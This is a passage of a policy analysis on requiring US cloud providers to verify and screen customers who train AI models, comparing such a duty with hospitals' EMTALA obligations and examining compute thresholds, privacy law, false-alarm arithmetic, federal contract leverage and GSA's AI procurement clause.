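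Even a well-chosen threshold covers only part of the danger. Egan and Heim addressed training and left the use of finished models for later work. A customer who downloads a capable model and runs it on a few rented chips might do serious harm without coming near a training threshold. Thresholds also do little about a hacker who needs one server for an afternoon, which is why Commerce's identity checks had no minimum size.

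### What the computing is for

Inferring the type of job from usage data, as Heim and colleagues proposed, is called workload classification. Different types of job tend to leave different traces. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A service that answers users' questions runs on smaller groups of chips, and its load rises and falls through the day. A provider can observe much of this from the size of the reservation, the electricity the chips draw and the volume of data moving between them.

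But providers could learn little about a job's purpose from these measurements. A laboratory training a biology model to design vaccines and a group training one to design pathogens could produce much the same readings. A customer could also disguise the pattern, perhaps by adding useless traffic or pausing the job at intervals. This would waste expensive chip time, but a well-funded customer might accept the cost. Heim and colleagues listed resistance to evasion among the problems researchers still had to solve. They based their judgement that classification is feasible on an analysis of the data providers hold, so it is weak evidence of how a classifier would perform against customers trying to fool it.

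The boundary between training and use has probably also become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers and then trains it based on how good they were. Much of the computing goes into running the model, so a classifier built to recognise training as one long synchronised calculation might mislabel the job.

Customers might have to supply proof of finer details themselves. Heim and colleagues describe "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields a customer's data even from the provider. They suggest that, with more research, customers could use this to prove facts about a job, such as whether they had run a particular safety test, without revealing the code or the model.

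Given these limits, classification is a better reason to question a customer than to refuse one. If a customer said it wanted to host a shopping website but the chips it rents appear to be training a large model, the provider has a good reason to call. The AGORA text required providers to describe, in a form sent to Commerce, the tools they used to detect large training runs, but it set no minimum accuracy for those tools.

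### Records, reports and refusal

A provider needs to be able to show later that it checked a customer. Commerce's proposed rule would have required providers to keep the customer's identifying information, a copy or description of any documents they relied on, the results of their checks and an explanation of how they resolved discrepancies. They would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The records could also help investigators trace an attack to a person, though two years may be too short if a customer trains a model and someone misuses it much later.

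Each provider would certify its programme to Commerce every year. The initial form included the number of foreign customers whose identity the provider had not verified, what it was doing about them and when it would cut them off. Commerce could demand the written programme within ten days, request an audit or carry out its own assessment. These powers partly make up for the lack of an injured patient to complain. They would reveal unfinished checks better than careless ones, because a customer who passed the check with a forged passport would be counted as verified.

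US providers would also have to make sure that any foreign company that resold their computing power ran a similar programme. If a provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This would put providers in the awkward position of inspecting their own customers.

The rule would also have required a provider to report when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a law firm's briefing, says that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer from wilful blindness. A provider could not ignore obvious signs, but one with a poor detection tool might honestly miss subtle ones.

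Under the proposed rule, a provider could let a customer use an account while checks continued, on terms such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring, instead of refusing service outright. The rule also called for some form of redress for customers whose identity the provider could not verify. Egan and Heim regard this flexibility as the main advantage of controlling rented computing instead of chip sales. A provider can see how much computing a customer uses and switch it off at any time, but nobody can take back an exported chip or control its use. For the same reason, they oppose a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. In their view, a few rented chips pose no strategic concern, and a ban would push China to build its own capacity or find other suppliers.

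### Commerce's rule and the objections to it

Commerce based the 2024 rule on two executive orders that drew on the president's emergency powers over foreign threats. The rule would have bound every American company that rented out servers, including those that offered free trials or cheap virtual machines, and none could have avoided it by giving up a federal payment. Because the emergency concerned foreign attackers, the rule would not have covered American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping to domestic customers who used enough computing to build the most advanced models, since American companies can also build dangerous models.

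Commerce listed the information a provider had to collect, so the rule would have avoided part of the weakness of EMTALA's "appropriate" examination. It left the method of verification more open, since a provider's programme had to suit its size, its products and the risks. Companies could also ask for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good programme for detecting and responding to "red flags" of abuse, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity. An exempt company would still have had to report large training runs.

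BIS had received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021, before it added the provisions on AI. Commenters generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, and many wanted broad record keeping. Others doubted that verification would work, because they thought malicious actors would know how to evade it. Most worried that compliance would be expensive, and some warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to companies based abroad. Many commenters wanted exemptions to reduce costs, but some thought exemptions would defeat the purpose.

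The objection about evasion is strongest for small customers. A hacker with a stolen identity and a stolen credit card can rent a server in minutes, and will rent another if the provider closes the account. Somebody who wants 10,000 advanced chips for three months has fewer providers to choose from, and has to negotiate a contract and move a large sum of money, which gives the provider more to check. Screening large customers is also more affordable, because an hour spent verifying a customer adds little to the cost of a $50 million contract but would make a $5-a-month account unprofitable. BIS acknowledged that the rule would impose compliance costs on at least some providers.

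The threat of lost business is harder to dismiss because it depends on what other countries do. Heim and colleagues also worried that oversight could make American providers less attractive to customers abroad, including foreign governments.

Commerce has not enacted the proposal, according to AGORA. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting provisions when he returned to office in January 2025. He had issued the order behind the identity checks at the end of his first term.

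In January 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, drafted a House bill that would revive the identity checks by statute. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would give Commerce 180 days to write rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers. If a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a category borrowed from the tax code, the provider would have to send its verification to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. Commerce would ban any such customer that it determined was using the service for cyberattacks.

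According to its title, Gottheimer's text is meant to reveal whether such entities are using American data centres to train AI models. But it sets no computing threshold or penalties and does not require providers to detect training. Commerce would have to fill these gaps in its regulations, as it tried to do in 2024. The draft would provide useful evidence through an annual report to Congress on the percentage of customers that are specified foreign entities and the percentage of those that have malicious intent. It also provides for a study of whether providers could screen such customers before they get access. The text is dated 11 January, and the space for its bill number is blank.

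The House passed a separate measure the next day by 369 votes to 22. According to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports at the time, and the bill would let it regulate remote access to controlled technology. BIS later restricted some of that access through an interim rule in November 2026. The House bill would give BIS power to license such access and punish violations, whereas Gottheimer's draft concerned what a provider must find out about its customers.

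### What a provider may look at and disclose

Privacy law gives a provider more freedom to examine its own systems than to tell the government what it finds. The main federal statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, applies to companies that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public, and it does little to stop them from looking at data on their own machines. Contracts, European data protection law and the customer's encryption may restrict them more. Measuring electricity use or counting chip-hours is the least intrusive kind of inspection.

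Under the Act, however, a provider generally may not volunteer the contents of a customer's files, or even records about the customer, to a government agency. It may do so if the customer consents, if someone faces death or serious injury, or if the provider needs to protect its own rights or property. Agencies can also compel disclosure with a warrant, court order or subpoena, depending on the information they seek. A provider that merely suspects a customer of training a model for a foreign military may not meet any of these conditions.

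Heim and colleagues point out that laws against child sexual abuse material already require providers to make some reports. Congress can therefore create a specific duty to report without giving the government access to all of a customer's files.

The Cloud Security Act would create another exception. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, announced it in June 2026. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, the bill would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. The Select Committee argues in *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that companies otherwise face "extraordinary legal risks" that discourage them from reporting.

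Moolenaar said that the bill would "require" providers to protect their products by verifying users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also described it as a know-your-customer mandate, using words that match the January draft. But the official title mentions only "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government", according to the legislative tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 9546 (119th)* (2026). The bill entered the House record on 30 June as H.R. 9546 and went to the Judiciary Committee.

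Voluntary reporting would help a provider that has noticed something and wants to tell the government, but it would do nothing about providers that never looked or would rather keep the customer. It also has a drawback for customers, because the government could receive information about them without first persuading a judge, and a company reported by mistake might never find out.

The same privacy law would also restrict reporting under a participation condition. Providers could use the law's existing exception for consent by asking customers to agree to reporting when they sign up. But a broad clause buried in standard terms might not count as valid consent, and a large customer might negotiate it away. A clear exception from Congress would be safer, and it could limit what providers report, for instance to a customer's identity and total computing use.

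### The arithmetic of false alarms

Dangerous customers are rare, so even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 20 are high-risk. Its check detects 90% of high-risk customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 18 of the 20. It will also flag 1% of the remaining 99,980, or about 1,000 innocent customers. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

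Only about one in 57 flagged customers is high-risk. If each case takes an investigator a day to clear, one person would need more than four years to get through them all. Refusing everyone on the list would turn away about 1,000 innocent customers to stop 18 dangerous ones, and reporting them all would overwhelm the government with useless reports. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help, but would still leave more than five false flags for every true one.

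If the provider instead checks only its 500 largest users, and 15 of the 20 high-risk customers are among them, the same check would flag an average of 13.5 high-risk customers and about five innocent ones. Nearly three quarters of the flags would be correct, and a small team could investigate each one properly. But the provider would not check the five smaller high-risk customers, so it would miss 6.5 high-risk customers on average instead of two.

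The case for a size limit is stronger if the worst dangers need a lot of computing, as Egan and Heim assumed. For cyberattacks run from a few servers, the limit would miss many of the people the government is looking for.

High-risk customers can also stay under the limit by splitting their orders among providers. If a provider classes anyone with 2,000 chips or more as a large user, a customer who needs 10,000 could rent 1,700 from each of six companies. The table shows what happens if ten of the 15 large high-risk customers do this and the provider no longer checks them.

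| | All customers checked | 500 largest checked | 500 largest checked, after ten split their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers in the checked group | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| False flags | About 1,000 | About 5 | About 5 |
| High-risk customers missed | 2 | 6.5 | 15.5 |

Some computing jobs are easier to split across providers than others. Training one large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so spreading them across six companies' data centres would slow the work. Running many copies of a finished model is much easier to divide because each copy can work by itself.

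A limit on total FLOP has a different gap, which is that a customer can split a training run across providers. The customer who needed 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train at one company for a month, save the partly trained model and continue at a second company, then a third. Each provider would supply about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the reporting threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none of them would report anything, and the customer would lose little more than the time needed to move the files.

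To catch this, somebody has to add up the customer's use across providers. Egan and Heim called for collaboration between providers, and for guidance on what competitors may share without breaking antitrust law. The ownership check would also matter here, since a careful customer would use a different company name with each provider. Providers could instead send their figures to the government to combine. But to find a job split among ten providers, the government would need reports on customers at a tenth of the original threshold. That would bring in many more innocent companies and more of the false alarms that the size limit was supposed to remove.

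## How far hospitals and cloud companies depend on federal payment

Screening costs a provider money and drives away some of its customers. If screening were a condition of receiving a benefit, a provider could avoid both losses by giving up the benefit. Hospitals have had the same choice since 1986, and about 98% of them take Medicare payments, according to StatPearls, an online medical reference. The large cloud companies earn a much smaller share of their revenue from the federal government, so they could give up federal payment more easily.

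### Why general hospitals stay in Medicare

Medicare paid for 27% of US hospital care in 2024, according to *National health care and Medicare spending* (2026), a data book from MedPAC, the independent commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, and a related scheme for children paid for another 20%.

Traditional Medicare's payments for ordinary inpatient and outpatient care made up about 13% of hospitals' operating revenue, according to MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026). That figure leaves out Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now account for about half of Medicare's hospital stays. These plans can generally use only hospitals that have a provider agreement, so a hospital that left Medicare would lose their patients too. The 27% figure is therefore the better measure of dependence.

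Medicare patients fill an even larger share of the beds, accounting for just under half of inpatient stays in 2024, according to MedPAC's *Acute inpatient services* (2026). The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2022), as updated in March 2026, reports that Medicare and Medicaid together paid for more than 70% of inpatient days but provided less than half of hospital revenue. The two programmes covered at least half of inpatient days at 96% of hospitals.

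The association publishes these figures to argue that the government pays too little, and MedPAC's data also show a shortfall. In 2024, hospitals spent about $112 on traditional Medicare patients for every $100 they received for treating them.

But that $112 includes a share of the cost of the building, the scanners and the night staff, and the hospital would still have to pay for most of these if its Medicare patients went elsewhere. It would also struggle to replace those patients. Hospitals filled only 72% of their bed days in 2024, so most already had room for more privately insured patients and had not found them. MedPAC found that the most common reason hospitals closed in 2024 and 2025 was too few patients, and a general hospital that gave up Medicare would create the same problem for itself.

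### What the duty costs hospitals

Nobody has a good figure for what EMTALA costs. Hospitals' totals for unpaid care include both emergency patients whom the law required them to treat and patients they would have treated anyway, out of charity or because state law required it. According to StatPearls, hospitals see EMTALA as an unfunded mandate. StatPearls mentions specialists who charge high fees for being on call and receiving hospitals that have to take more uninsured transfers, but it gives no total cost.

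Medicare pays for some of this care, though not through EMTALA. Since 2014 it has made "uncompensated-care payments" to hospitals from a pool that grows when more Americans lack insurance. MedPAC reports that the pool rose from $5.7 billion in 2025 to $7.7 billion in 2026. KFF's *Key Facts About Hospitals* puts the country's hospital spending in 2023 at $1.5 trillion, so the 2026 pool equals about half a percent of that total.

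Hospitals with many uninsured patients have another reason to stay in Medicare. If they left, they would lose their share of the pool and might still have to treat some of those patients. Similarly, a government that wanted cloud companies to accept a screening duty could pay part of the cost of the checks.

The House Judiciary Committee feared that EMTALA would close emergency rooms. StatPearls says that many smaller hospitals are closing theirs and lists this among the law's burdens, but gives no numbers. MedPAC's recent figures on hospital closures don't suggest that the law is a main cause. Thirteen hospitals closed in 2024 and 17 or 18 in 2025, depending on the MedPAC report, and they mostly cited low patient numbers and other financial reasons.

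Some struggling hospitals have closed their wards and kept the emergency department. Since 2023, Medicare has offered a special status, the rural emergency hospital, to those that stop admitting inpatients but keep emergency care open around the clock. There were 38 of them in 2024, and MedPAC counted 11 more conversions in 2025. These conversions suggest that emergency care was not the main drain on the hospitals' finances. However, Medicare gave the 38 hospitals more than $100 million in extra payments, which may explain their choice.

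All this evidence is recent and concerns whole hospitals, so it does not rule out that EMTALA caused emergency departments to close in its first years. Some states already had their own rules before 1986, so a useful test would be whether closures rose more in states without them after the federal law took effect.

### How much federal money reaches cloud companies

The federal government does not publish a reliable total for its cloud spending. Several years ago, civilian agencies stopped reporting what they actually spent, and their earlier figures were "wildly inconsistent" with contract data, according to Deltek's *Cloud Computing in the FY 2025 Federal IT Budget Request* (2024). Deltek, which tracks government contracts, found that agencies requested $8.3 billion for cloud computing for fiscal year 2025. That figure covers only civilian agencies, according to the trade publication Data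 Center Dynamics.

Estimates that include defence are higher. The *U.S. Federal Cloud Ecosystem Report* (2025), by the market research firm TBR, puts spending at roughly $17 billion in the 2024 fiscal year and $20 to $21 billion in 2025, and forecasts more than $30 billion by 2028. Deltek forecasts $30.3 billion for 2028. Steady growth between the 2025 and 2028 figures would put 2026 spending at about $24 billion.

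Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle do not disclose how much of their cloud revenue comes from the federal government, but we can estimate a ceiling for the largest three from market data. Businesses worldwide spent $143 billion on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and the three companies took 67% of it, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), which uses Synergy Research Group's data. At that rate, they would earn about $383 billion a year. Even if they received all of the $24 billion, federal money would be about 6% of their cloud revenue.

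The true figure is probably well below that, because much of the $24 billion pays for other things. In fiscal year 2023, about a quarter of federal cloud spending went to engineering work. Software subscriptions are the most common type of cloud service that agencies buy, and small businesses received $4.4 billion in 2025, according to Deltek's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026).

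Large companies would receive about $7 billion if a quarter of the money still goes to engineering, half of the rest pays for computing infrastructure, and they win 78% of that half, as they did in 2023. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google took all of it, it would be just under 2% of their revenue. The infrastructure share is a guess, and the estimates may miss classified contracts. If the government spent twice what TBR estimates, the ceiling would rise from about 6% to 12.5%.

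A single company could depend on federal work more than the group does as a whole. The table shows each company's dependence if it won the entire $24 billion and if it won a quarter of it. The revenue figures for Amazon and Google come from Haranas's coverage, including *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*, and Microsoft's is based on its 20% market share.

| Company | Cloud revenue, annual rate in mid-2026 | Federal share if it won everything | Federal share if it won a quarter |
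|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $169 billion | 14% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft | $114 billion | 21% | 5.2% |
| Google | Nearly $100 billion | 24% | 6% |

Oracle's cloud business is smaller, so the same contract would matter more to it. Federal work worth $2 billion would be 10% of a $20 billion cloud business but little more than 1% of Amazon's. Neoclouds do not publish the federal share of their revenue either. They mostly rent chips to AI developers and other cloud companies, so their direct federal revenue is probably close to zero. Some may earn federal money indirectly by renting capacity to a hyperscaler that serves an agency.

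Private demand is also growing faster than federal spending. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was $100 billion in the second quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it had reached $168 billion (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). It grew by $25 billion in that last quarter alone, slightly more than the federal government's estimated cloud spending for the whole year. At these rates, the federal share of the world market fell from about 5% to 3.6% in little more than a year. Medicare's share of hospital spending has changed much less since the early 2000s, when it was a little over 30%. A condition tied to federal cloud spending might therefore work when Congress passed it but be too weak a few years later.

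### When a company would accept the condition

A company that cares only about profit accepts the condition if

profit lost by leaving > compliance cost + profit lost from customers driven away

The profit a company would lose by leaving depends on its federal revenue and its contribution margin, which is the share of each dollar of sales left after subtracting the costs it would avoid by not making the sale. For example, when a patient goes elsewhere, a hospital saves the cost of that patient's drugs but still has to pay for the building.

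A hospital with revenue of $500 million a year, 27% of it from Medicare, would lose $135 million in revenue without its Medicare patients. If every $100 of that revenue comes with $112 of costs, as in traditional Medicare, and 40% of those costs are fixed, the hospital would save about $67 for every $100 of revenue it lost. That would leave it $33 worse off per $100, or about $44 million over the year. If it had earned the average operating margin of 6.5%, its profit of $32.5 million would become a loss of about $12 million.

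Suppose that EMTALA costs this hospital $15 million a year in unpaid care and administration that it could otherwise avoid, and drives away no paying patients. The hospital would stay in Medicare, because $44 million is much more than $15 million. Leaving would save it money only if Medicare's share of its revenue fell below about 9%.

The result depends heavily on fixed costs. If they were only 20% of the total, losing Medicare would cost the hospital about $14 million, slightly less than it would save by leaving. An established general hospital can't easily cut its fixed costs that far, because it already has the building and must staff it at night. A company planning a new, small hospital can keep its fixed costs low.

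The formula predicts who signs up, but a hospital can stay in Medicare without fully meeting the duty. For-profit hospitals have more than twice as many EMTALA violations per million emergency visits as nonprofit ones, according to StatPearls. How well a hospital complies depends on enforcement, and fines have been small and rare, so it might spend much less than $15 million on compliance.

Consider­ing a hypothetical cloud company with $100 billion of annual revenue, 4% of it federal (the middle of the rough range of 2% to 6%), leaving the federal market would cost $1.6 billion a year in profit at a contribution margin of 40%. If compliance cost $200 million a year and screening drove away 1% of private sales, the company would lose $960 million of revenue and, with it, $384 million of profit. Accepting the screening condition would then cost $584 million a year in total. On these assumptions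 the company would accept, because leaving would cost more.

The federal share at which this company would be indifferent is

f = (C ÷ (R × m) + d) ÷ (1 + d)

where C is the compliance cost, R is total revenue, m is the contribution margin and d is the fraction of private sales that screening drives away. With the numbers above, the company would leave if its federal share were below 1.5%. The table shows what happens if screening drives away more of its customers.

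| Private sales lost to screening | Yearly cost of accepting | Company leaves if federal share is below | Decision at a 4% federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.58 billion | 1.5% | Accept |
| 3% | $1.35 billion | 3.4% | Accept |
| 5% | $2.12 billion | 5.2% | Leave |

The threshold stays close to the percentage of private sales lost. Compliance costs matter much less for a company of this size, since doubling them to $400 million would raise the threshold by only about half a percentage point. A company with a 4% federal share would therefore accept a screening duty even if it lost up to about 3.6% of its private sales as a result.

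It is hard to know whether screening would cost that much. Few customers are high-risk, but some customers of AI data centres spend billions of dollars a year, and turning away one or two of them could cost a provider that much. Legitimate customers might also leave because they disliked the questions or the delay. Screening only the largest customers would annoy fewer people, but those are the customers whose departure would cost the provider the most.

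A company's losses would also depend on whether its rivals accepted the screening requirement. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all accepted, a customer who objected would have to find capacity in the remaining third of the market. If only one accepted, the customer could move to either of the others. Each company might therefore be willing to accept if the others did, but not to go first. Hospitals had less reason to worry about this, because offering to examine patients doesn't drive them away.

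The shortage of AI chips reduces these losses for now. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said demand for AI would outpace the company's capacity through 2027, according to Haranas. A provider that has sold out can rent a departing customer's chips to the next one in the queue, so it loses less if it drives away a customer, including the government. If it could replace half of both losses, the threshold in the first row would rise only from 1.5% to 2%. However, some agencies need separate, specially secured data centres, which would be harder to rent to anyone else, and that would make a provider more reluctant to give up federal work.

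A neocloud would probably refuse. If it had revenue of $5 billion and earned 0.5% of that from federal contracts, giving up those contracts would cost it $10 million a year in profit. Compliance at the larger company's rate of 0.2% of revenue would also cost $10 million, so it would have no reason to accept even if it kept every customer. Because it is smaller, compliance would probably take a larger share of its revenue. Neoclouds cannot easily do without Nvidia's chips, so access to those chips might provide more leverage over them than federal money does.

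### Reasons to stay besides current profit

In the last row of the table, the company would be about $500 million a year better off if it left. It might still stay if federal work had other benefits worth at least that much.

Security clearances are one such benefit. A provider needs cleared staff and approved buildings to handle classified work, and both take a long time to obtain. A provider that left and later wanted to return would have to rebuild them while a competitor ran the agencies' systems. The loss of one year's profit therefore understates what a provider would give up by leaving.

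Reputation could also matter. A bank choosing a cloud provider may be reassured that the government trusts that provider with sensitive data. If the provider gave up its federal contracts to avoid checking its customers, the bank might wonder who those customers were. But foreign customers could distrust a provider that checked them for the U.S. government.

Companies may also accept a condition now in the hope of larger defence contracts later. Brookings, a research institute, found that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $4.3 billion in 2024 to $90.7 billion in 2026, when it made up 98.9% of the federal total. Actual spending is much lower, because potential value assumes that the government uses every option in every contract. If the department spent a fifth of the 2026 amount each year, all of it with the three largest cloud companies, the ceiling on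 their federal share would rise from about 6% to 11%. The real effect would be smaller, because much of the money will go to other companies.

Amazon seems to expect government business to grow. In June 2026 it announced several multi-billion-dollar cloud and AI initiatives for the public sector, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Spending Billions on Public Cloud and AI Efforts* (2026).

Because the Pentagon accounts for nearly all the AI contract value, the threat behind a screening condition would depend largely on whether the department would drop a supplier it relied on. It might be even more reluctant to do so than CMS is to end a hospital's agreement.

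A company may also give up federal work for other reasons. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. The contract was small compared with Google's revenue, which probably made the decision easier.

### Hospitals that turned Medicare down

Nutex Health, the Houston company that declines Medicare at most of its hospitals, can be used to test the formula. It earned $875 million in 2025, only 1% of it from Medicare and Medicaid, according to Bannow's STAT investigation, *The ERs that can turn patients away* (2026). That share is far below the 9% at which the example hospital would leave, but it is low partly because Nutex declines Medicare. It is more useful to ask what Nutex would gain by joining.

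Nutex's hospitals had almost 200,000 visits in 2025 and earned about $4,400 per visit. Idaho's Blue Cross plan told Bannow that the company often sought ten times what Medicare would pay. If Medicare paid a tenth of Nutex's average, or $440 per visit, and joining Medicare brought in 20,000 more patients a year, the extra revenue would be about $9 million before the cost of treating them. Nutex made a gross profit of $444 million in 2025, so it would be worse off if EMTALA's duties reduced that profit by 2%. This estimate is rough because the tenfold figure comes from an insurer that disputes Nutex's bills, and it refers to what Nutex asked for, which may be more than it received.

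Nutex's chief executive, Tom Vo, gave Bannow the simpler explanation that a contract with CMS involves a lot more rules and restrictions. These are compliance costs in the formula.

Nutex also built its hospitals in areas where it would depend less on Medicare. Hospitalogy (2025), a health business newsletter, criticised it for choosing areas with many privately insured people, but acknowledged that other hospital companies do the same. Eight of Nutex's hospitals are in Texas. According to the American Hospital Association, Medicare and Medicaid cover at least two-thirds of inpatient days at 51% of Texas hospitals, compared with 80% of hospitals nationally. For-profit ownership alone does not explain Nutex's choice, because for-profit general hospitals made a small profit on traditional Medicare patients in 2024, while nonprofit ones lost money on them.

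Nutex's gross profit fell from $179 million in 2021 to $13 million in 2022, when a new federal law, the No Surprises Act, stopped emergency providers from billing patients for whatever their insurers had refused to pay. Nutex then began sending most of its bills to an arbitration process created by the same law, and by 2025 its revenue had nearly quadrupled. Arbitration made each private patient much more valuable to Nutex, which made Medicare's rates less attractive by comparison. Demand for AI could likewise make federal contracts less attractive to cloud companies.

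Vo says Nutex screens every patient anyway and follows EMTALA voluntarily. Robert Behounek, a 34-year-old with chest pain and no insurance, told Bannow that a receptionist at a Nutex hospital in Albuquerque asked him to pay first and that nobody examined him. He drove to another hospital, where doctors found that he had heart failure and had already had a minor heart attack. Nutex said its records did not support the accounts of the patients Bannow interviewed. CMS cannot resolve the dispute by sending inspectors to check the log at a hospital without a provider agreement. The government would have the same difficulty with a cloud company that turned down the condition but promised to screen its customers anyway.

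So far, opting out has had little effect on emergency care nationally. Nutex has 27 hospitals and another 15 in development, compared with about 4,400 general hospitals nationwide. Several other companies run similar businesses, though many small emergency departments belong to ordinary hospitals that take Medicare. The cloud market is far more concentrated, so one company opting out could matter much more. If Microsoft turned down a screening condition, the condition would not cover a fifth of the world market.

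Each hospital decides separately whether to participate in Medicare, so Nutex accepts it at two of its hospitals without taking on the duty at the other 25. A cloud company could try the same thing by putting its federal work in a subsidiary. In the example, it would keep the $1.6 billion of federal profit, screen only the subsidiary's customers, who are mostly government agencies, and lose no private customers. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover the parent company and all its affiliates.

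## Federal contract, land and funding terms that could carry the duty

The federal government pays cloud companies for services, and it also lets them lease federal land, get permits faster and deduct the cost of chips from their taxable profits sooner. Officials could make customer screening a condition of any of these benefits. But most existing federal conditions cover only the product, site or project that the government is paying for. A screening duty with the same scope would not cover a provider's private customers, who include nearly all the dangerous ones.

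### FedRAMP approval

A cloud service normally needs approval from FedRAMP before a federal agency uses it. The government started this security programme in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The provider draws a boundary around the machines, software and staff that will handle agency data. An outside assessor tests the security controls inside the boundary, and the provider keeps reporting on them afterwards. Other agencies can then rely on the same approval instead of repeating the review.

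Officials could add customer checks to the FedRAMP controls, and the assessors could test them on visits they already make. But FedRAMP approval covers a particular service, so a provider could move its riskier customers to a service without approval. Amazon, for example, runs separate regions called GovCloud for government work. Some of its ordinary regions also have FedRAMP approval, so the checks would cover some private customers, but Amazon would decide which. A neocloud that sells nothing to agencies doesn't need approval. Like hospital accreditors, the assessors have a conflict of interest, because the companies they assess pay them.

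### Section 889 and the whole company

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 reaches much further. It covers telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and certain products from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, which make radios and surveillance cameras. According to the government's list of *Section 889 Policies*, Part A bars agencies from buying systems that depend on this equipment. Part B, which took effect in August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such systems anywhere in its business. If a company's warehouses relied on Hikvision cameras, an agency could not renew the company's contract for unrelated office software.

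Part B is the closest existing parallel to EMTALA in federal contracting, since the government uses its own purchases to change how a company behaves when it works for someone else. Under the interim rule (*Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08; Introduction*, Federal Register, 2020), a company had to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it used the equipment, state the result when it bid for a contract, and report anything it discovered later. Officials expected companies to track their equipment and train their purchasing staff.

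Officials estimated that the Section 889 rule would cost contractors $12 billion or more in the first year. Nearly all of that came from assuming that each of 102,792 contractors would spend three hours on a statement for each of 378 awards a year, at $94.76 an hour. Officials added $11 billion for the government's time in reading the statements. Later that year they let companies certify annually, though companies that did use the equipment still had to give details with each bid, as the law firm Wiley describes in *Section 889 Second Interim Rule to Require Annual Part B Compliance Certification* (2020). By the same arithmetic, one statement a year from every contractor would cost only about $29 million.

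The best-known part of the cost was thus mostly paperwork that the government could remove. Officials had no reliable data on the cost of searching for the equipment or replacing it, so they left both out of their estimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), a business lobby, said that replacement could take several months and cost a great deal. An association of rural wireless companies estimated that the law would affect at least a quarter of its carriers. For customer screening, the lesson is to have providers certify once a year and to expect the main costs to come from the checks and the lost customers.

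Section 889 is a weaker model for enforcement because the reasonable inquiry it requires covers information the company already has and need not include an audit. This may be adequate for equipment, which usually carries its maker's name, but not for customers who hide their identities.

A company that makes a false statement risks losing its contract and paying damages. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has cheated the government can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This would give cloud employees a reason to report skipped checks. The remedy is uncertain, though, because a federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that such private suits are unconstitutional.

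Part B also binds only the company that signs the contract, which leaves the subsidiary loophole open. Officials considered extending Part B to American parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pressed them to keep the definition narrow.

Officials predicted that some companies would leave the federal market, particularly in commercial and digital services, and that agencies might find no supplier where the government was a small part of the market. Cloud computing fits that description. Until August 2022, the law therefore let the head of an agency give a company a single temporary waiver if the company listed all the equipment it used and presented a plan to remove it. The agency first had to consult the intelligence services. A screening condition could allow similar waivers where an agency depends on a provider that needs time to build its checks.

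### What agencies require of AI suppliers

Current purchasing rules for AI are mostly about the product. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-22, which told agencies to prefer American AI, avoid depending on one supplier and stop suppliers from training on non-public government data without permission. In December 2025 it issued another on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models, two principles from an order by President Trump. The Defense Department sent its contracting staff guidance on the same principles in October 2026 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

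The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, spent most of 2026 writing a standard AI clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cited the budget office's memo. According to a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the draft would have required suppliers to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for "any lawful" purpose, and would have barred those systems from refusing requests because of the suppliers' own policies. GSA withdrew the broad licence in June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

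GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies only when the government is buying AI. It normally excludes AI that a contractor uses internally, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The supplier has seven days to report a change that weakens the model's safeguards. It must report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

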